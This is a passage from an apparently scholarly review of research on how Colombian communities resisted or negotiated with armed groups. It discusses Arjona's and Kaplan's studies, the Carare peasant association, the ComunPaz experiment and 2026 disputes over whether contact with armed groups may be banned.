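The 29 percent with good institutions is a share of communities, while the 30 percent under aliocracy is a share of cases, each case being one armed group in one community in one year. The two figures would look the same if armed groups had chosen at random where to hold back, so their similarity doesn't show that the groups held back where institutions were good, as the theory predicts. Arjona's book tests that prediction with a statistical analysis of the pairs and with case studies. Lupu (2020) found the evidence persuasive in *Civil Wars and Their Aftermath*, a review of eight books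 on the subject.

Arjona's results depend heavily on how she measured the quality of local institutions. She used short surveys built around vignettes, or brief descriptions of imaginary situations. Because people everywhere react to the same descriptions, their answers are easier to compare than answers to a direct question about whether the council was respected. For some communities, she also did longer interviews and consulted written sources.

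Most of this information is recollection. The fieldwork ran from 2004 to 2012, but the theory concerns institutions before the first armed group came, which in Toribío means before the early 1980s. People who kept the FARC at a distance may remember their old council as stronger than it was, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. People who suffered under broad rule might instead idealise what came before, and that would hide a real connection. The surveys alone can't show which error is larger. The problem is smallest where a community left written records, as the indigenous movement around Toribío did.

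### The villages of Viotá

Comparing villages in different parts of the country leaves open other explanations for how armed groups treat them. A village may have good institutions because it is remote, or because its people own their land or share a language, and any of these might also change how an armed group treats it. Arjona (2016), in *Institutions, Civilian Resistance, and Wartime Social Order*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing three villages in one municipality, Viotá, in the coffee-growing region of central Colombia. She treated them as a natural experiment, in which history rather than a researcher had given similar places different conditions, and traced how the quality of their institutions affected how the FARC ruled them.

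Arjona gives the villages invented names to protect the people she interviewed. Two of them, Librea and Zama, lie less than two kilometres apart, and the FARC controlled the area around them for about twelve years. In Librea, the FARC made the final decision in every dispute between neighbours. It decided what the shops could sell, when people had to be home and who had to leave for good, and it handled divorces, inheritances and arguments over land borders. Most residents cooperated. A local leader told Arjona that the guerrillas, not the state, ruled the village.

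The FARC wanted the same in Zama. According to a peasant leader there, its fighters at first only passed through and asked for a few things, such as that nobody talk to the army. Then they began to set rules. But the villagers went on bringing their disputes to the peasant leaders and deciding important matters at their own meetings. Whenever the FARC tried to go further, the villagers limited its influence. "They didn't rule us," the leader said, though he added that people had to obey in some ways because the guerrillas had the weapons.

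The villages are so close together that differences in terrain or in the reach of the state can hardly explain what happened. The FARC's ideology cannot explain it either, because the same organisation governed both. This makes Viotá better evidence for the theory than any single success story. But neighbouring villages can affect each other, and a commander who already had Librea's full cooperation may have needed Zama's less. Three villages are also too few to show how often good institutions have this effect.

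The people of Zama had autonomy, but unlike the Peace Community, they did not refuse all cooperation. They obeyed the order not to talk to the army, and an irregular force needs little more than that silence to stay hidden. Arjona's theory explains how a village keeps its own government under an armed group. Refusing the group every kind of help is harder, and good institutions may not be enough to make it possible.

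### Keeping an armed group at a distance

Communities preserved their autonomy largely through diplomacy. Colombian law lets rural Afro-Colombian communities govern themselves through community councils, and one of these led the village in the Medio Atrato that banned fighters from its houses and school. According to Arjona, the FARC came peacefully, said it was there to protect the villagers and promised to respect their council. When its 43rd Front later settled in the area day and night, the council explained its statutes to the commander before any dispute arose. He then knew what people would object to and whom he would be dealing with, and the FARC governed through aliocracy until other armed groups arrived.

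The indigenous community of Caño Mochuelo, in the department of Arauca, had to defend its autonomy more than once. The FARC arrived in 1987 and invited people to meetings, but the local authorities insisted on keeping their own politics and organisation. For about three years the guerrillas accepted this, behaved with discipline and asked for only small contributions. Around 1990 a new commander began to interfere and threatened the community. Its leaders asked for a meeting and explained their institutions again. The FARC then tried to win over individual members, until the others noticed and expelled the collaborators from the community's political organisations. After that, the guerrillas respected the community's autonomy again for many more years.

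The FARC's behaviour changed when its commander did, although the community's institutions stayed the same, so institutions cannot be the whole explanation. They do help to explain why the new policy failed. If people had ignored their leaders, the community could not have removed the collaborators, and the FARC would have gained a foothold without fighting.

In Puerto Gaitán, on the eastern plains, paramilitaries agreed to leave an indigenous community alone. Their commander, Guillermo Torres, later suggested that it start a cooperative with his help and advice, and he offered it weapons for its defence. The community refused each time. Its governor told Arjona that accepting would have meant losing their autonomy, and they held off the paramilitaries for more than 15 years.

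None of these accounts shows a commander backing down because he feared mass disobedience. Torres said he held back because the community had no dealings with guerrillas. Arjona infers the threat of disobedience from the outcome. That explanation fits, but a commander might also hold back because he saw nothing in the village worth the trouble.

The people of Medio Atrato, Caño Mochuelo and Puerto Gaitán are Afro-Colombian or indigenous, with traditional authorities or councils of their own and a strong sense of who belongs. Perhaps this shared identity held them together and would have done so even with worse institutions. Ethnicity was not essential, though, since the villagers of Zama were peasants, and migrants had founded the settlement in the Nudo de Paramillo only in the 1970s. The migrants lived at least a day's journey from the nearest town and built their institutions around a cooperative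 that at one point owned more than a thousand cows. Within a generation, these institutions were strong enough for them to confront a FARC commander.

### Toribío and the Indigenous Guard

Toribío, in the mountains of Cauca, is Arjona's fullest example of a community that rejected an armed group's rule outright. Its people belong to the Regional Indigenous Council of Cauca, which indigenous communities founded in 1971 to recover their land and strengthen their *cabildos*, or village councils. The movement trained its own teachers, taught people about indigenous law and won back about 60,000 hectares by 2005. Most people in these communities accepted the cabildos' authority and obeyed them.

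The FARC reached Toribío in the early 1980s and tried to regulate many parts of local life. One resident recalled that the guerrillas issued rules, people didn't really follow them, and over time the rules disappeared. Most people still treated the cabildo as the authority. The FARC's attacks became more frequent later, as Cauca grew in military importance, so the disobedience seems to have begun before the worst of the violence. This order matters because full resistance usually provokes violence, and after a few years it is hard to tell whether people are resisting an armed group's rule or its killings.

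In 2004 a FARC commander stopped the mayor of Toribío, Arquímedes Vitonás Noscué, on his way home from Caquetá. The FARC had ordered all mayors to resign, and the commander asked why he was still in office. When Vitonás answered that the community had elected him, not the FARC, and that he obeyed the community, the commander kidnapped him.

About four hundred members of the Indigenous Guard went looking for the captured mayor. Indigenous communities in Cauca had created the Guard in 2001 as an unarmed civil defence force under the cabildos. Its roughly 6,000 volunteers, who included women, teenagers and old people, raised the alarm when fighters were near, recovered bodies and freed kidnap victims. The search party searched the mountains until it found the FARC guerrillas, then surrounded them carrying only ceremonial canes and demanded the mayor's release, which the guerrillas granted.

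The threat of collective action is visible in Toribío, whereas Arjona has to infer it elsewhere. Four hundred people left home to face armed men, and they could do so because they already had an organisation that they trusted to summon them. But unlike most villages, Toribío also belonged to a regional movement with a long political record, so its success is weaker evidence of what an isolated village council could achieve.

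### Villages caught between several groups

San José de Apartadó fits the theory less well, because Arjona's predictions about resistance apply to places that one armed group controls. Arjona expects disorder when rivals are fighting over a place, when a group cannot discipline its own fighters, and sometimes during peace negotiations. In a contested place, a commander who may be driven out next month gains little from keeping promises, and he needs his men for the fighting. A village's threat to disobey also matters much less to him, because he may not be there to benefit from its future cooperation.

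Yet most campaigns of organised refusal in Colombia, including all three that Masullo studied, began in such places. Arjona acknowledges that most cases of organised resistance came after long and intense violence rather than in response to an attempt at broad rule. The people of San José had lived under the FARC for years without declaring neutrality. They declared it in 1997 because of the killing, and they wanted above all to stay alive on their land.

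Arjona's account does not explain well why communities like this one want to resist, but it may still be right about how they manage it, because the Peace Community could not have survived without rules that its members accepted and obeyed. It made most of those rules during the crisis, with help from the church and Cinep, and built up its work groups after the FARC had killed Ramiro Correa. Good institutions therefore seem to matter for refusal even where they did not exist beforehand, though a village that has to create them while under attack will lose many people as it learns.

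Researchers know less about how people think when several armed groups compete for their support. *Out-Competing Rivals*, by De Bruin, Levy and colleagues, proposes that local norms, social networks and the goods and services on offer shape how civilians compare would-be rulers. The paper is about how people judge rival groups against one another, whereas a peace community rejects all of them.

### When war changes the institutions

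Armed groups also change local institutions, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In *Local Institutions and Armed Group Presence in Colombia*, Gáfaro, Ibáñez and Justino (2014) compared neighbouring pairs of rural communities that were socially and economically alike but differed in whether an armed group was present. Across 222 communities, they found that more people took part in local organisations where an armed group was present. The increase came mainly from attendance at meetings of political organisations such as juntas, while fewer people took part in decisions. The effect was stronger where the group had stayed longer.

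Gáfaro and colleagues think armed groups had captured the organisations in such villages by bringing in their own leaders and supporters, and by forcing people to attend meetings and join in public works. They consider this a better explanation for the full meetings than a thriving civil society. They also point out that the strength of a village's institutions may affect where armed groups go. The groups may seek out villages with weak institutions, which are easier to take over, or attack those with strong institutions that resist. This is why the researchers compared neighbouring villages rather than all villages with an armed group against all those without one.

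A later analysis, *Community organization and armed group behaviour*, reached a different result. It used the changes in armed presence during the peace talks with the FARC and found that participation fell in some communities when a group was present. Participation is evidently a poor guide to whether people run their own affairs. Arjona's measure, based on whether people accepted and obeyed the rules, is better as long as it describes the period before the armed group came.

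Larratt-Smith (2020) compared a unit of Marxist guerrillas with a unit of paramilitaries and found that both took over existing civic organisations and created new ones. *Gone with the Rebels* (Gutiérrez and Voyvodic, 2025) describes three former FARC strongholds, where the group often worked through juntas. The FARC supplied villages with model rulebooks that covered everything from the slaughter of animals to religious worship, and each village wrote its own version. From the mid-2000s the junta's conciliation committee normally heard disputes, and the FARC enforced its decisions and stepped in only for matters such as rape, murder and informing. One resident explained that people respected the junta because the guerrillas backed it.

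These juntas might have seemed to meet both of Arjona's tests, since people accepted their rulings and obeyed them. Events in the municipality of Argelia, in Cauca, show how much of that obedience depended on the FARC. The FARC was observing a ceasefire there in 2016 when villagers caught a man they believed had informed for the army. They took him to the FARC's camp, but the guerrillas would not deal with him. After tense negotiations the villagers agreed to hand him over to the government, and then a masked man, thought to work for the local cocaine laboratories, shot him dead in front of everyone. A delegation went back to the camp to complain that order had collapsed and that the FARC had left community leaders to handle the problem.

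An institution that needs an armed group to enforce its decisions cannot organise resistance to that group. Lupu raises a related worry about Oliver Kaplan's research on juntas, asking how anyone could know in advance whether a well-organised community will restrain violence or add to it. Strong community organisations helped carry out the killing in Rwanda, and in Guatemala communities that had suffered intense violence formed civil patrols that later turned to vigilantism. Lupu also questions how far theories developed mostly in Colombia apply elsewhere, though Arjona believes her theory does.

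### Strengthening institutions on purpose

If good institutions help people keep armed groups out, a government might try to improve them. Blair, Moscoso-Rojas and colleagues (2022) tested one such attempt, a programme called ComunPaz, in *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War*. The Colombian government's planning department, the United Nations Development Programme and CERAC, a research centre in Bogotá, ran the programme in 2018 and 2019 in areas the FARC had once dominated. They wanted villagers to have somewhere to take their disputes before another armed group offered to settle them.

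The researchers selected 149 rural communities and randomly assigned 72 of them to the programme, with the rest as a comparison group. Each of the 72 was to receive four days of workshops over three months for junta members, police officers and police inspectors (municipal officials who deal with petty crime and quarrels between neighbours). Other residents joined on the last day. Participants learned who is legally responsible for which cases. They also agreed on a "response route", a chart showing where to take each kind of dispute, and put it up in the village. The programme took about ten hours and cost roughly $1,000 per community. About seven months after it ended, the researchers surveyed 18 residents and eight local leaders in each community.

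The programme lowered the share of leaders who reported an unresolved dispute in the previous six months by about nine percentage points, from 58 percent in the comparison communities. Reports of violent disputes fell by about five points from 20 percent, but this result was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Residents reported no clear change in either kind of dispute in their own households. Junta leaders described more trust among their members, and police inspectors became much more likely to trust the juntas.

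Residents also relied less on armed groups. The share who thought their neighbours would take a hypothetical dispute to an armed group fell by 27 percent, and the share who thought their neighbours did so with real disputes fell by almost half. These are relative falls from low starting levels. In the comparison communities, about 6 percent of residents expected their neighbours to take a hypothetical dispute to an armed group, and fewer than 1 percent had asked one for help with an actual dispute. A separate test, which let people answer without revealing their own conduct, found no effect, though it had little power to detect one.

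The programme did not change several things that matter for Arjona's theory. People did not take more disputes to the junta or the police, and residents thought no better of their junta than before. They did not learn more about its legal powers, and they were no more likely than other villagers to agree on who should settle which disputes. Blair and colleagues asked who was resolving the disputes, if neither the junta nor the state was getting more of them. The most likely explanation they found was that fewer disputes arose, but the evidence for this was weak.

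In Arjona's terms, ComunPaz may have made local rules somewhat more effective without making the junta more legitimate to villagers. That is a reasonable result for ten hours of workshops. Legitimacy probably takes longer to build. The indigenous movement in Cauca had been active for about a decade before the FARC came to Toribío.

The experiment could not show whether better institutions would help people refuse an armed ruler, because the researchers left out municipalities where violence or active armed control would have endangered participants. Armed groups appeared in 23 of the 72 communities during the study, but none had established control. The programme also worked by bringing juntas closer to the police, which makes sense after a peace agreement. In a village watched by both guerrillas and paramilitaries, a junta leader would have risked his life by keeping a police commander's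 number on his phone.

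## Community organisation and the techniques of self-protection

Even a village with a respected council has to decide what to do when a gunman comes looking for one of its residents. The political scientist Oliver Kaplan has studied such decisions in Colombia. In *Resisting War*, Kaplan (2017) argues that social cohesion and local organisation let civilians use nonviolent techniques, some open and some hidden, to limit what armed groups do to them. These include avoidance, cultures of peace, dispute resolution, deception, protest and negotiation. He also writes about early warning networks.

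Cohesion is roughly how far neighbours trust one another, while organisation means the councils and associations through which they act together. A community can have one without the other, such as a close-knit hamlet where nobody can call a meeting, or a village whose junta has all its officers but whose residents dislike each other. Kaplan's subject is also wider than Masullo's. He studies how communities keep making their own decisions and how fewer of their people die, whether or not they refuse every armed group. For example, a village that pays the guerrillas a tax can still run a warning network.

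### Keeping out of the way

Avoidance is the simplest technique. People stay off certain paths, keep conversations with fighters short and find reasons to be elsewhere when a patrol comes through. The patrol then has fewer chances to ask for anything, and its enemies have less reason to suspect the villagers of helping it. A family can do this alone, but it works better if everyone does, because a household that still talks to soldiers will then stand out.

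Early warning networks carry news of fighting from one village to the next, so that people can stay indoors or leave in time. They change who is in an armed group's path, but not what the group wants or knows. A network needs reliable people in several villages and an agreed way of reaching them. A message that soldiers are at the bridge would be just as useful to the guerrillas, so a careful network would tell people which road to avoid without saying who is on it.

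Villagers can deceive an armed group by claiming not to know a man's whereabouts or by disguising a protest as something harmless, as the students of San Carlos did with their board games. Anyone can lie, but a lie about the whole village lasts only if other households tell the same one, so deception takes more organisation when a commander could question more people. Deception can also undermine negotiation, because a commander who catches the council lying once has little reason to believe its later promises.

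### Giving neighbours less to denounce

Kalyvas has documented that in many wars people denounce their neighbours to settle private scores. A man who wants his cousin's land can tell the paramilitaries that the cousin feeds guerrillas. Arjona stresses that an armed group gains authority by settling disputes. A village that settles its own disputes denies the group this source of authority and, in Kaplan's account, also leaves armed groups with fewer accusations to act on, many of them false. To do this, the village needs someone whose rulings people accept and who can hear a quarrel before one of the parties goes to a commander.

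Kaplan's "culture of peace" is a set of shared norms against violence and against taking part in the war. Kaplan (2013) argues in *Nudging Armed Groups* that these norms make residents less likely to become involved with armed groups. The groups then have fewer recruits and informers, and their rivals have fewer people to suspect. Committees cannot create these norms quickly, but regular meetings help to spread them.

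### Protest and negotiation

Fighters often call a whole village together to demand money or support because it is quicker than going house to house. A mid-level commander may attend with bodyguards, ordinary fighters and a few civilian collaborators. If the villagers object together, everyone present hears the objection and knows that the others heard it too. Kaplan calls this common knowledge and says it matters most after the fighters return to camp.

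Some of the combatants who watch a protest together may believe in the cause but dislike killing civilians, and have kept quiet for fear of being the only one. Kaplan calls them "swing" combatants. The protest lets them talk about the killings without seeming to bring them up unprompted. If enough of them do, they may be able to stand up to a violent commander and change what the group considers acceptable. A farmer's private complaint to the commander doesn't give them that opportunity.

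Kaplan expects this to work where civilians are organised, the fighters disagree among themselves about violence, and the group is moderately disciplined. He expects little effect on groups that already behave well or on those bent on extermination. GSDRC, a research service that summarised the article, notes that the group must also be willing to meet civilians. Protest is therefore no use against a force that would rather destroy a defiant village than talk to it.

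Kaplan supports the argument with evidence on FARC units in Colombia and insurgents in Syria. This evidence can show that fighters behaved better after a protest, but it is much harder to show that changed norms were the reason. A commander might restrain his men because he needs the villagers to stay silent. Collective protest is not always necessary, as the local leader in Caquetá showed when he pleaded for the addicts.

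Negotiation requires the most organisation. The village tells a commander what it will and won't do, and usually assures him that it will not help his enemy either. This gives him some certainty about a place he cannot watch all the time. But he can rely on the assurance only if the people who give it can make their neighbours keep to it. If a farmer then sells food to the other side, the commander learns that the representatives cannot speak for the village.

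### The peasant association of the Carare

The Peasant Worker Association of the Carare River, or ATCC, combined several of these techniques. It is based in La India, a settlement in the department of Santander, and its members come from hamlets in several municipalities. *El orden desarmado*, an official history by Aguilera Peña, Restrepo Castañeda and colleagues, describes what they had already lived through. During the 1970s, left-wing politicians sat on Cimitarra's town council while the FARC's influence grew, and some peasants joined the guerrillas' cells and militias. The army responded with checkpoints, curfews, mass arrests and torture. From 1983, paramilitaries from Puerto Boyacá, allied with drug traffickers and army counterinsurgency units, terrorised the area.

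In February 1987, leaders of several village councils met secretly at night after several armed groups had told residents to leave, join one of them or die. Kaplan (2017), in *The Institution of the ATCC*, describes the leaders as respected family men who knew each other well. They ruled out an alliance with either side because the other would have killed them, and after some argument they also rejected taking up arms. They decided that the residents would stay, run their own affairs and take no part in the war.

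Then they went out in motor-canoes to find the armed groups and tell them. The talks lasted many months, and to general surprise the groups accepted. Hernández Delgado and Roa Mendoza's *Experiencia de resistencia civil de la Asociación de Trabajadores Campesinos del Carare* also attributes the association's agreements to dialogue with every party to the conflict. Ten years later, the founders of San José did not negotiate first, and the attacks began within days. The comparison doesn't prove that negotiation made the difference, because the armed groups in Urabá may have been less willing to accept any arrangement. But the Carare leaders had a clear advantage because they already ran village councils. When they promised a commander that residents would stay out of the war, he had some reason to think they could keep that promise.

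### How the association handled an accusation

An agreement of this kind is most likely to fail when an armed group suspects an individual. A commander who hears that a farmer is an informer may decide to kill him, despite having promised to spare the community. In the Carare, many people's pasts could look suspicious to the paramilitaries because peasants had once served in guerrilla militias. The association therefore set up a procedure for investigating threats against suspected collaborators, which Kaplan's *Protecting civilians in civil war* (2013) examines in detail.

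When the association learns that an armed group has accused or threatened someone, its leaders find out what the accusation is and whether it has any basis. They then go to the group and speak for the accused. The leaders who do this work are called conciliators. One resident told Kaplan in 2007 that without the association's mediation "I'd be dead now", and that it had saved the lives of many other accused people.

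A commander has a selfish reason to listen to the association's findings. Suppose the paramilitaries hear that ten people are helping the guerrillas, but only three of them are. If they kill all ten, they remove three informers and give the families of seven innocent people a reason to help the guerrillas. If the association can show that five of the seven are innocent, the paramilitaries can leave those five alone and lose nothing. Kaplan describes the investigations as a way to clear some of the "fog of war", which is Kalyvas's identification problem from the villagers' point of view.

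The same example shows a difficulty for a community that has promised to give no information to anyone. Before the association spoke, each of the ten people had a 30 percent chance of being an informer. After it cleared five of them, the chance for each of the other five doubled to 60 percent, because all three informers were in that group. Although the association accused nobody, it gave the paramilitaries information and put the two innocent people it could not clear in greater danger.

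The association could only avoid this if it could also speak in favour of the guilty. Kaplan's article describes the procedure as a way to change the minds of residents who were inclined to take part in the war, as well as to establish the facts. If the leaders can talk a man out of informing, they can assure the commander that he will cause no more trouble, without discussing what he did before. Such an assurance is closer to a promise about his future conduct than to a report.

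This makes discipline essential. If the man goes back to informing, the leaders will have misled an armed commander, who will be less inclined to believe them about the next person. They would have to stop him or stop speaking for him, and in the Carare a man who lost the association's protection could have been killed. The Peace Community of San José instead expelled such people and offered armed groups no guarantees about individuals. Its rule was purer, but an accused member had no one to go to the commander on his behalf.

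### Did it reduce violence?

Counts of killings leave out threats that came to nothing, so Kaplan held focus groups with the association's conciliators and built a database that included threats they had defused as well as acts of violence. He then asked whether the local procedure helped explain who was harmed, or whether Kalyvas's theory, based on which group controlled the territory, was enough alone. He concluded that the procedure limited violence.

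One weakness of the method is that the conciliators were describing their own work, and people generally remember a neighbour they saved better than one who left quietly after a threat. Even when a threat ended peacefully, mediation may not have been the reason, because armed groups threaten far more people than they kill.

Kaplan (2017) sets out a broader test in *Supplementary Documentation on the ATCC*. He divides the history of the Carare into three periods, compares the area with neighbouring communities that probably faced the same armed units in similar country, and asks what would have happened under different conditions. He mainly wants to explain why the Carare had almost no violence in the 1990s, when much of Colombia was becoming more dangerous. He considers whether the cause could have been shifts in territorial control, national trends and peace overtures, changes in rebel discipline,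 or international support. His own explanation is that the investigations and residents' pacifist norms together kept violence low, as long as the armed groups were not too hostile to the association's existence.

Kaplan had seven possible causes and only one association, too few cases to separate them. He reached eleven cases by counting periods, neighbouring areas and imagined alternatives. The comparison with neighbouring areas is valuable because it makes a general lull in the region a less likely explanation. The imagined alternatives are weaker evidence, since each depends on Kaplan's judgement about what would have happened. The condition about hostility also makes the theory impossible to disprove if the only sign that a group was too hostile is that it killed people.

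The association's best decade began with a massacre on 26 February 1990, when gunmen murdered its president, Josué Vargas, other leaders and the journalist Silvia Duzán. The association won the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize, the same year. Aguilera Peña and colleagues describe stagnation after the killings, a later redesign of the organisation, and continuing violence and spreading coca cultivation between 1994 and 2010, so the calm that Kaplan describes was neither complete nor permanent. Kaplan's *Resisting War* discusses the later return of violence alongside coca growing and migration. Coca growing and migration could plausibly weaken such an arrangement, because coca gives armed groups more to fight over and newcomers never made the original promises.

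### Juntas and killings across the country

The Carare is famous partly because its people survived, and studying only famous survivors would make almost any technique look effective. Kaplan therefore also ran a statistical study of all Colombian municipalities and found lower homicide rates where there were many juntas, according to a review of his book by Binningsbø, a peace researcher in Oslo. Kaplan then chose towns for detailed study using statistical matching, which pairs places that are alike in other measured ways. This guards against picking only places that fit his theory.

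Kaplan's doctoral thesis, *Civilian autonomy in civil war* (2010), from which the book grew, concludes that better-organised communities suffered less violence, other things being equal. A correlation between juntas and lower violence could also arise because violence destroys juntas, or because juntas thrive where armed groups happen to be lenient. The thesis examines both possibilities and concludes that differences in organisation were not simply a product of earlier conflict or of permissive armed groups. The book also considers coca, economic inequality and terrain as influences on violence.

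People often put the size of the effect at 25 percent. InterAction's *Resisting War*, a notice about a United States Institute of Peace panel on the book of the same name, mentions a 25 percent reduction in violence "in some cases" where communities are more organised. The notice doesn't give a margin of error or specify which communities it compares or how much more organised they were. A reduction of that size would matter a great deal, but the figure is too imprecise to estimate what one more junta, or a better one, would achieve, and it does not mean that any organised village can expect a quarter fewer deaths.

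The number of juntas is also a crude measure of the organisation Kaplan's theory describes. It ranks a place with ten councils that meet only to share out a politician's favours above a place with one council that can stand up to a commander. High attendance at meetings may also reflect coercion, as Gáfaro and colleagues suspected. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are no reason to dismiss the result. A more serious problem is that places with many juntas may also have had better roads, older settlements or more honest mayors. Statistical controls can account for these differences only if someone has measured them. The national study makes it less likely that the Carare was a fluke, while the case studies are better evidence of how organisation might save lives.

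### Outside help in El Bagre

Kaplan examined whether outsiders could help communities protect themselves by strengthening their organisation. He studied El Bagre, a municipality in Antioquia that several armed groups fought over after the FARC left in 2016. Its juntas were weaker than those in many other parts of Colombia, though a regional human rights and peace organisation, AHERAMIGUA, also worked there. According to Peace Science Digest's *Colombia in Focus*, which summarises his 2021 study, Kaplan travelled with a delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross in March 2017. He interviewed local leaders and Red Cross staff, and sat in on a training session, a focus group and a meeting about transitional justice.

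The communities used many of the techniques already described. They passed warnings between villages, kept away from fighters, promoted pacifist norms, and talked to armed groups or protested against them. Like the association in the Carare, they also investigated people suspected of collaborating so that they could vouch for the innocent.

The Red Cross reminded armed groups of the laws of war and gave villagers safe places to meet and train. It could sometimes get senior commanders to restrain their fighters, and it helped communities talk to paramilitaries, who were harder for villagers to influence. The villagers gave the Red Cross local legitimacy and a way to communicate with people in the area. Residents said that armed groups stayed away while Red Cross staff were present.

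The Red Cross would not intervene when a group threatened a particular person, partly because it lacked the information to judge the threat, but it could help that person leave the area. The association in the Carare did its most important work in these cases, and its aim was to let people stay. The Red Cross's neutrality also kept it from working closely with groups it considered too political.

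Kaplan concluded that the Red Cross mainly increased the confidence and protective capacity of communities that were already better organised. Its staff looked for cohesive communities because their work depended on them, so the weakest villages got the least help despite needing it most. Villagers might also feel bolder with the Red Cross behind them than its occasional visits could justify. Kaplan drew these findings from interviews and observation during one trip with the Red Cross itself. They are good evidence of how people there understood their protection, but they cannot show how many attacks the Red Cross prevented.

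### Captured juntas and exposed leaders

Blair and colleagues write that the FARC and other armed groups tried, in many cases successfully, to co-opt juntas and govern through them. An armed group that controls a junta can use most of the techniques Kaplan describes for its own purposes. Meetings gather people to hear a commander speak, messengers report to him, and inquiries into suspected informers help him find people working for his enemies.

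Rodríguez-Castellanos's *Beyond Rebel Governance*, a 2026 conference paper about former FARC strongholds, argues that villagers helped to build wartime order through their juntas instead of merely accepting or rejecting the FARC's version of it. They contributed money and labour, organised communal work, enforced rules and settled quarrels about land and debts. They sometimes resisted armed groups and the government and sometimes cooperated with them, so juntas cannot be sorted neatly into free and captured ones.

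She tracks *convivencia*, the ability to live together in harmony, after the FARC demobilised. Her measures include whether people obey community rules, turn out for communal work and resolve their disputes. She argues that local institutions can persist and adapt when armed enforcement recedes. The collapse of order in Argelia suggests the opposite, but both findings can be true of different villages, or even of different tasks in one village, where neighbours may be able to mend a road without a guerrilla watching but unable to stop a lynching.

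The test of a junta's capacity for noncooperation is whether it can refuse its armed patron on something that matters. Obeying an order to clear a path does not show whether it can, but a junta that hands over the name of a suspected informer has failed the test, however well it runs the school.

Organisation also makes a community's leaders easier for an armed group to identify and kill. The Carare association lost its president in the murders of 1990, and San José lost many of its council members and coordinators. Negotiation exposes people more than avoidance or deception, because it needs a few spokesmen whom the commander knows by sight and expects to see again. A community can rotate its delegates, as San José does through frequent elections, but each new delegate has to earn the commander's trust from the beginning. The Carare association survived the loss of its president, which suggests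 that it did not depend on him alone.

### When talking to armed groups is an offence

Every armed group in the Carare had to agree to talk, but a negotiated refusal also depends on the state allowing such talks. In August 2026 Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, told military commanders that "absolutely nobody is authorised" to communicate with armed groups, and that anyone who did so would face the courts. Leonardo González Perafán, the director of the peace research institute Indepaz, replied on 26 August in a column, *Presidente, hablar no es un delito* (2026). He accepted that a government may decline to hold political negotiations, but objected to a ban on all contact.

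He wrote that Colombians talk to armed groups to free a hostage, recover a body, evacuate the wounded, get food into a besieged village or bring home a recruited child. Often the villagers have to do the talking themselves, because they are the ones facing the gunmen. Churches and humanitarian organisations have acted as go-betweens for decades. He also argued that a president cannot turn people into criminals by making a speech, and pointed out that Britain kept channels open to the IRA while fighting it.

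Soon afterwards, the president also ordered the extradition to the United States of five people who had taken part in peace talks (Godoy, 2026, *De la Espriella ordena la extradición a EEUU de cinco personas*). Extradition normally rests on criminal charges abroad, so the order did not itself make taking part a crime, but it gave others a reason to hesitate before joining such talks.

In early September, President De la Espriella told mayors and governors that they could not pursue "negotiations, agreements or clandestine contacts" with terrorist organisations on their own, because that power belonged to the national government (Marín, 2026, *De la Espriella amenaza con acciones judiciales a mandatarios que negocien*). Iván Cepeda, the opposition leader in the Senate, responded by accusing the president of trying to criminalise people who advocate a negotiated peace (Partido Comunista Colombiano,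 2026, *El Gobierno de De la Espriella criminaliza a defensores de la paz*).

The warning to mayors and governors is easier to defend than the one in August, because officials' deals with armed groups carry risks that a mother asking for her son back does not create. A mayor who makes a private deal with a commander may trade away public money or police protection that is not his to give, and fifty local truces could let an armed group concentrate its men elsewhere.

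González Perafán's distinction between negotiating and saving lives covers her case well, and it also covers a conciliator who pleads for an accused neighbour. It applies less clearly to the founding of the Carare association. The peasants who founded it approached several illegal armed groups and reached an understanding with them about how everyone would behave in the peasants' territory. That was an agreement by almost any definition, and it was also how the peasants avoided being killed or driven out. A law that allowed only emergency contacts would protect the conciliator's visit but might forbid the agreement that gave the commander a reason to receive him.

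A general ban would also be hard for villagers to obey, since fighters usually start the conversation. When a commander summons the whole village, residents must either go and risk prosecution or stay home and risk violent retaliation. Avoidance, deception and early warning would still be lawful. Refusal without any talks would be too, but many people in San José were killed for refusing that way.

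The need for local contact may be growing. El Espectador's *Fin del diálogo con la CNEB aumenta el riesgo de enfrentamientos* (2026) reported in October that the national ombudsman had issued an early warning for Ricaurte and Mallama, two municipalities in the south-western department of Nariño. The ombudsman expected a greater risk of fighting there because talks had ended between the government and the CNEB, an alliance of FARC dissidents.

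## Norms, political ideas and leaders

The peasants of the Carare negotiated their refusal with the armed groups. The founders of San José declared theirs without asking anyone, and the students of San Carlos never declared theirs. But in all three places, the state had little presence and paramilitaries were moving into territory that the FARC had long controlled. More than half the residents of San Carlos and San José had already fled when the campaigns there began.

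Masullo attributes the difference to people's beliefs. In his view, a rise in violence makes a community want to refuse, and its ideas then influence how it does so. Communities with strong norms against violence are likely to refuse without weapons, and those whose members have spent years in movements against the government or employers are more likely to refuse openly. But these beliefs have little effect until somebody applies them to the present danger and persuades others to act. Masullo calls such people political entrepreneurs, and they may be local leaders or outside allies, such as priests.

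Political entrepreneurs are limited in what they can persuade a village to believe. The early Vietnamese communists, educated in Europe or in French schools, at first failed to recruit peasants because they used concepts that meant nothing to the peasants. A campaign that offends a large part of the village will probably collapse, so a leader may also profess the neighbours' beliefs without holding them. The theory therefore doesn't depend on leaders being sincere.

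### How Masullo compared the campaigns

Masullo conducted over 150 interviews in 2014 and 2015 during fieldwork with participants, leaders, church workers, party members, and serving and former fighters. He checked their accounts against newspapers, meeting minutes and other documents from the time, then compared the campaigns in pairs.

Joppaz and the Peace Community of San José faced similar threats from similar armed groups, so the danger and the type of enemy don't easily explain why one campaign was disguised and the other public. But San José was much better organised, and well-organised people may dare to do more. Masullo therefore also compared San José with the Carare association, or ATCC, which was about as well organised but less confrontational.

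The Carare also provided a harder test of the argument about norms, because some of the most influential founders there wanted to take up arms. In San Carlos and San José, hardly anyone seriously proposed fighting, so it is difficult to say whether norms against violence stopped anyone from doing so.

| Campaign | Who promoted nonviolence | Influence of left-wing politics | Capacity to organise | Form of refusal |
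| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joppaz | Catholic Church | None | Lower | Disguised |
| Carare association | Adventist Church | Weak | High | Negotiated |
| Peace Community of San José | Catholic Church | Strong | High | Declared |

These are Masullo's own ratings, and the "none" for Joppaz is open to question.

### Board games after curfew

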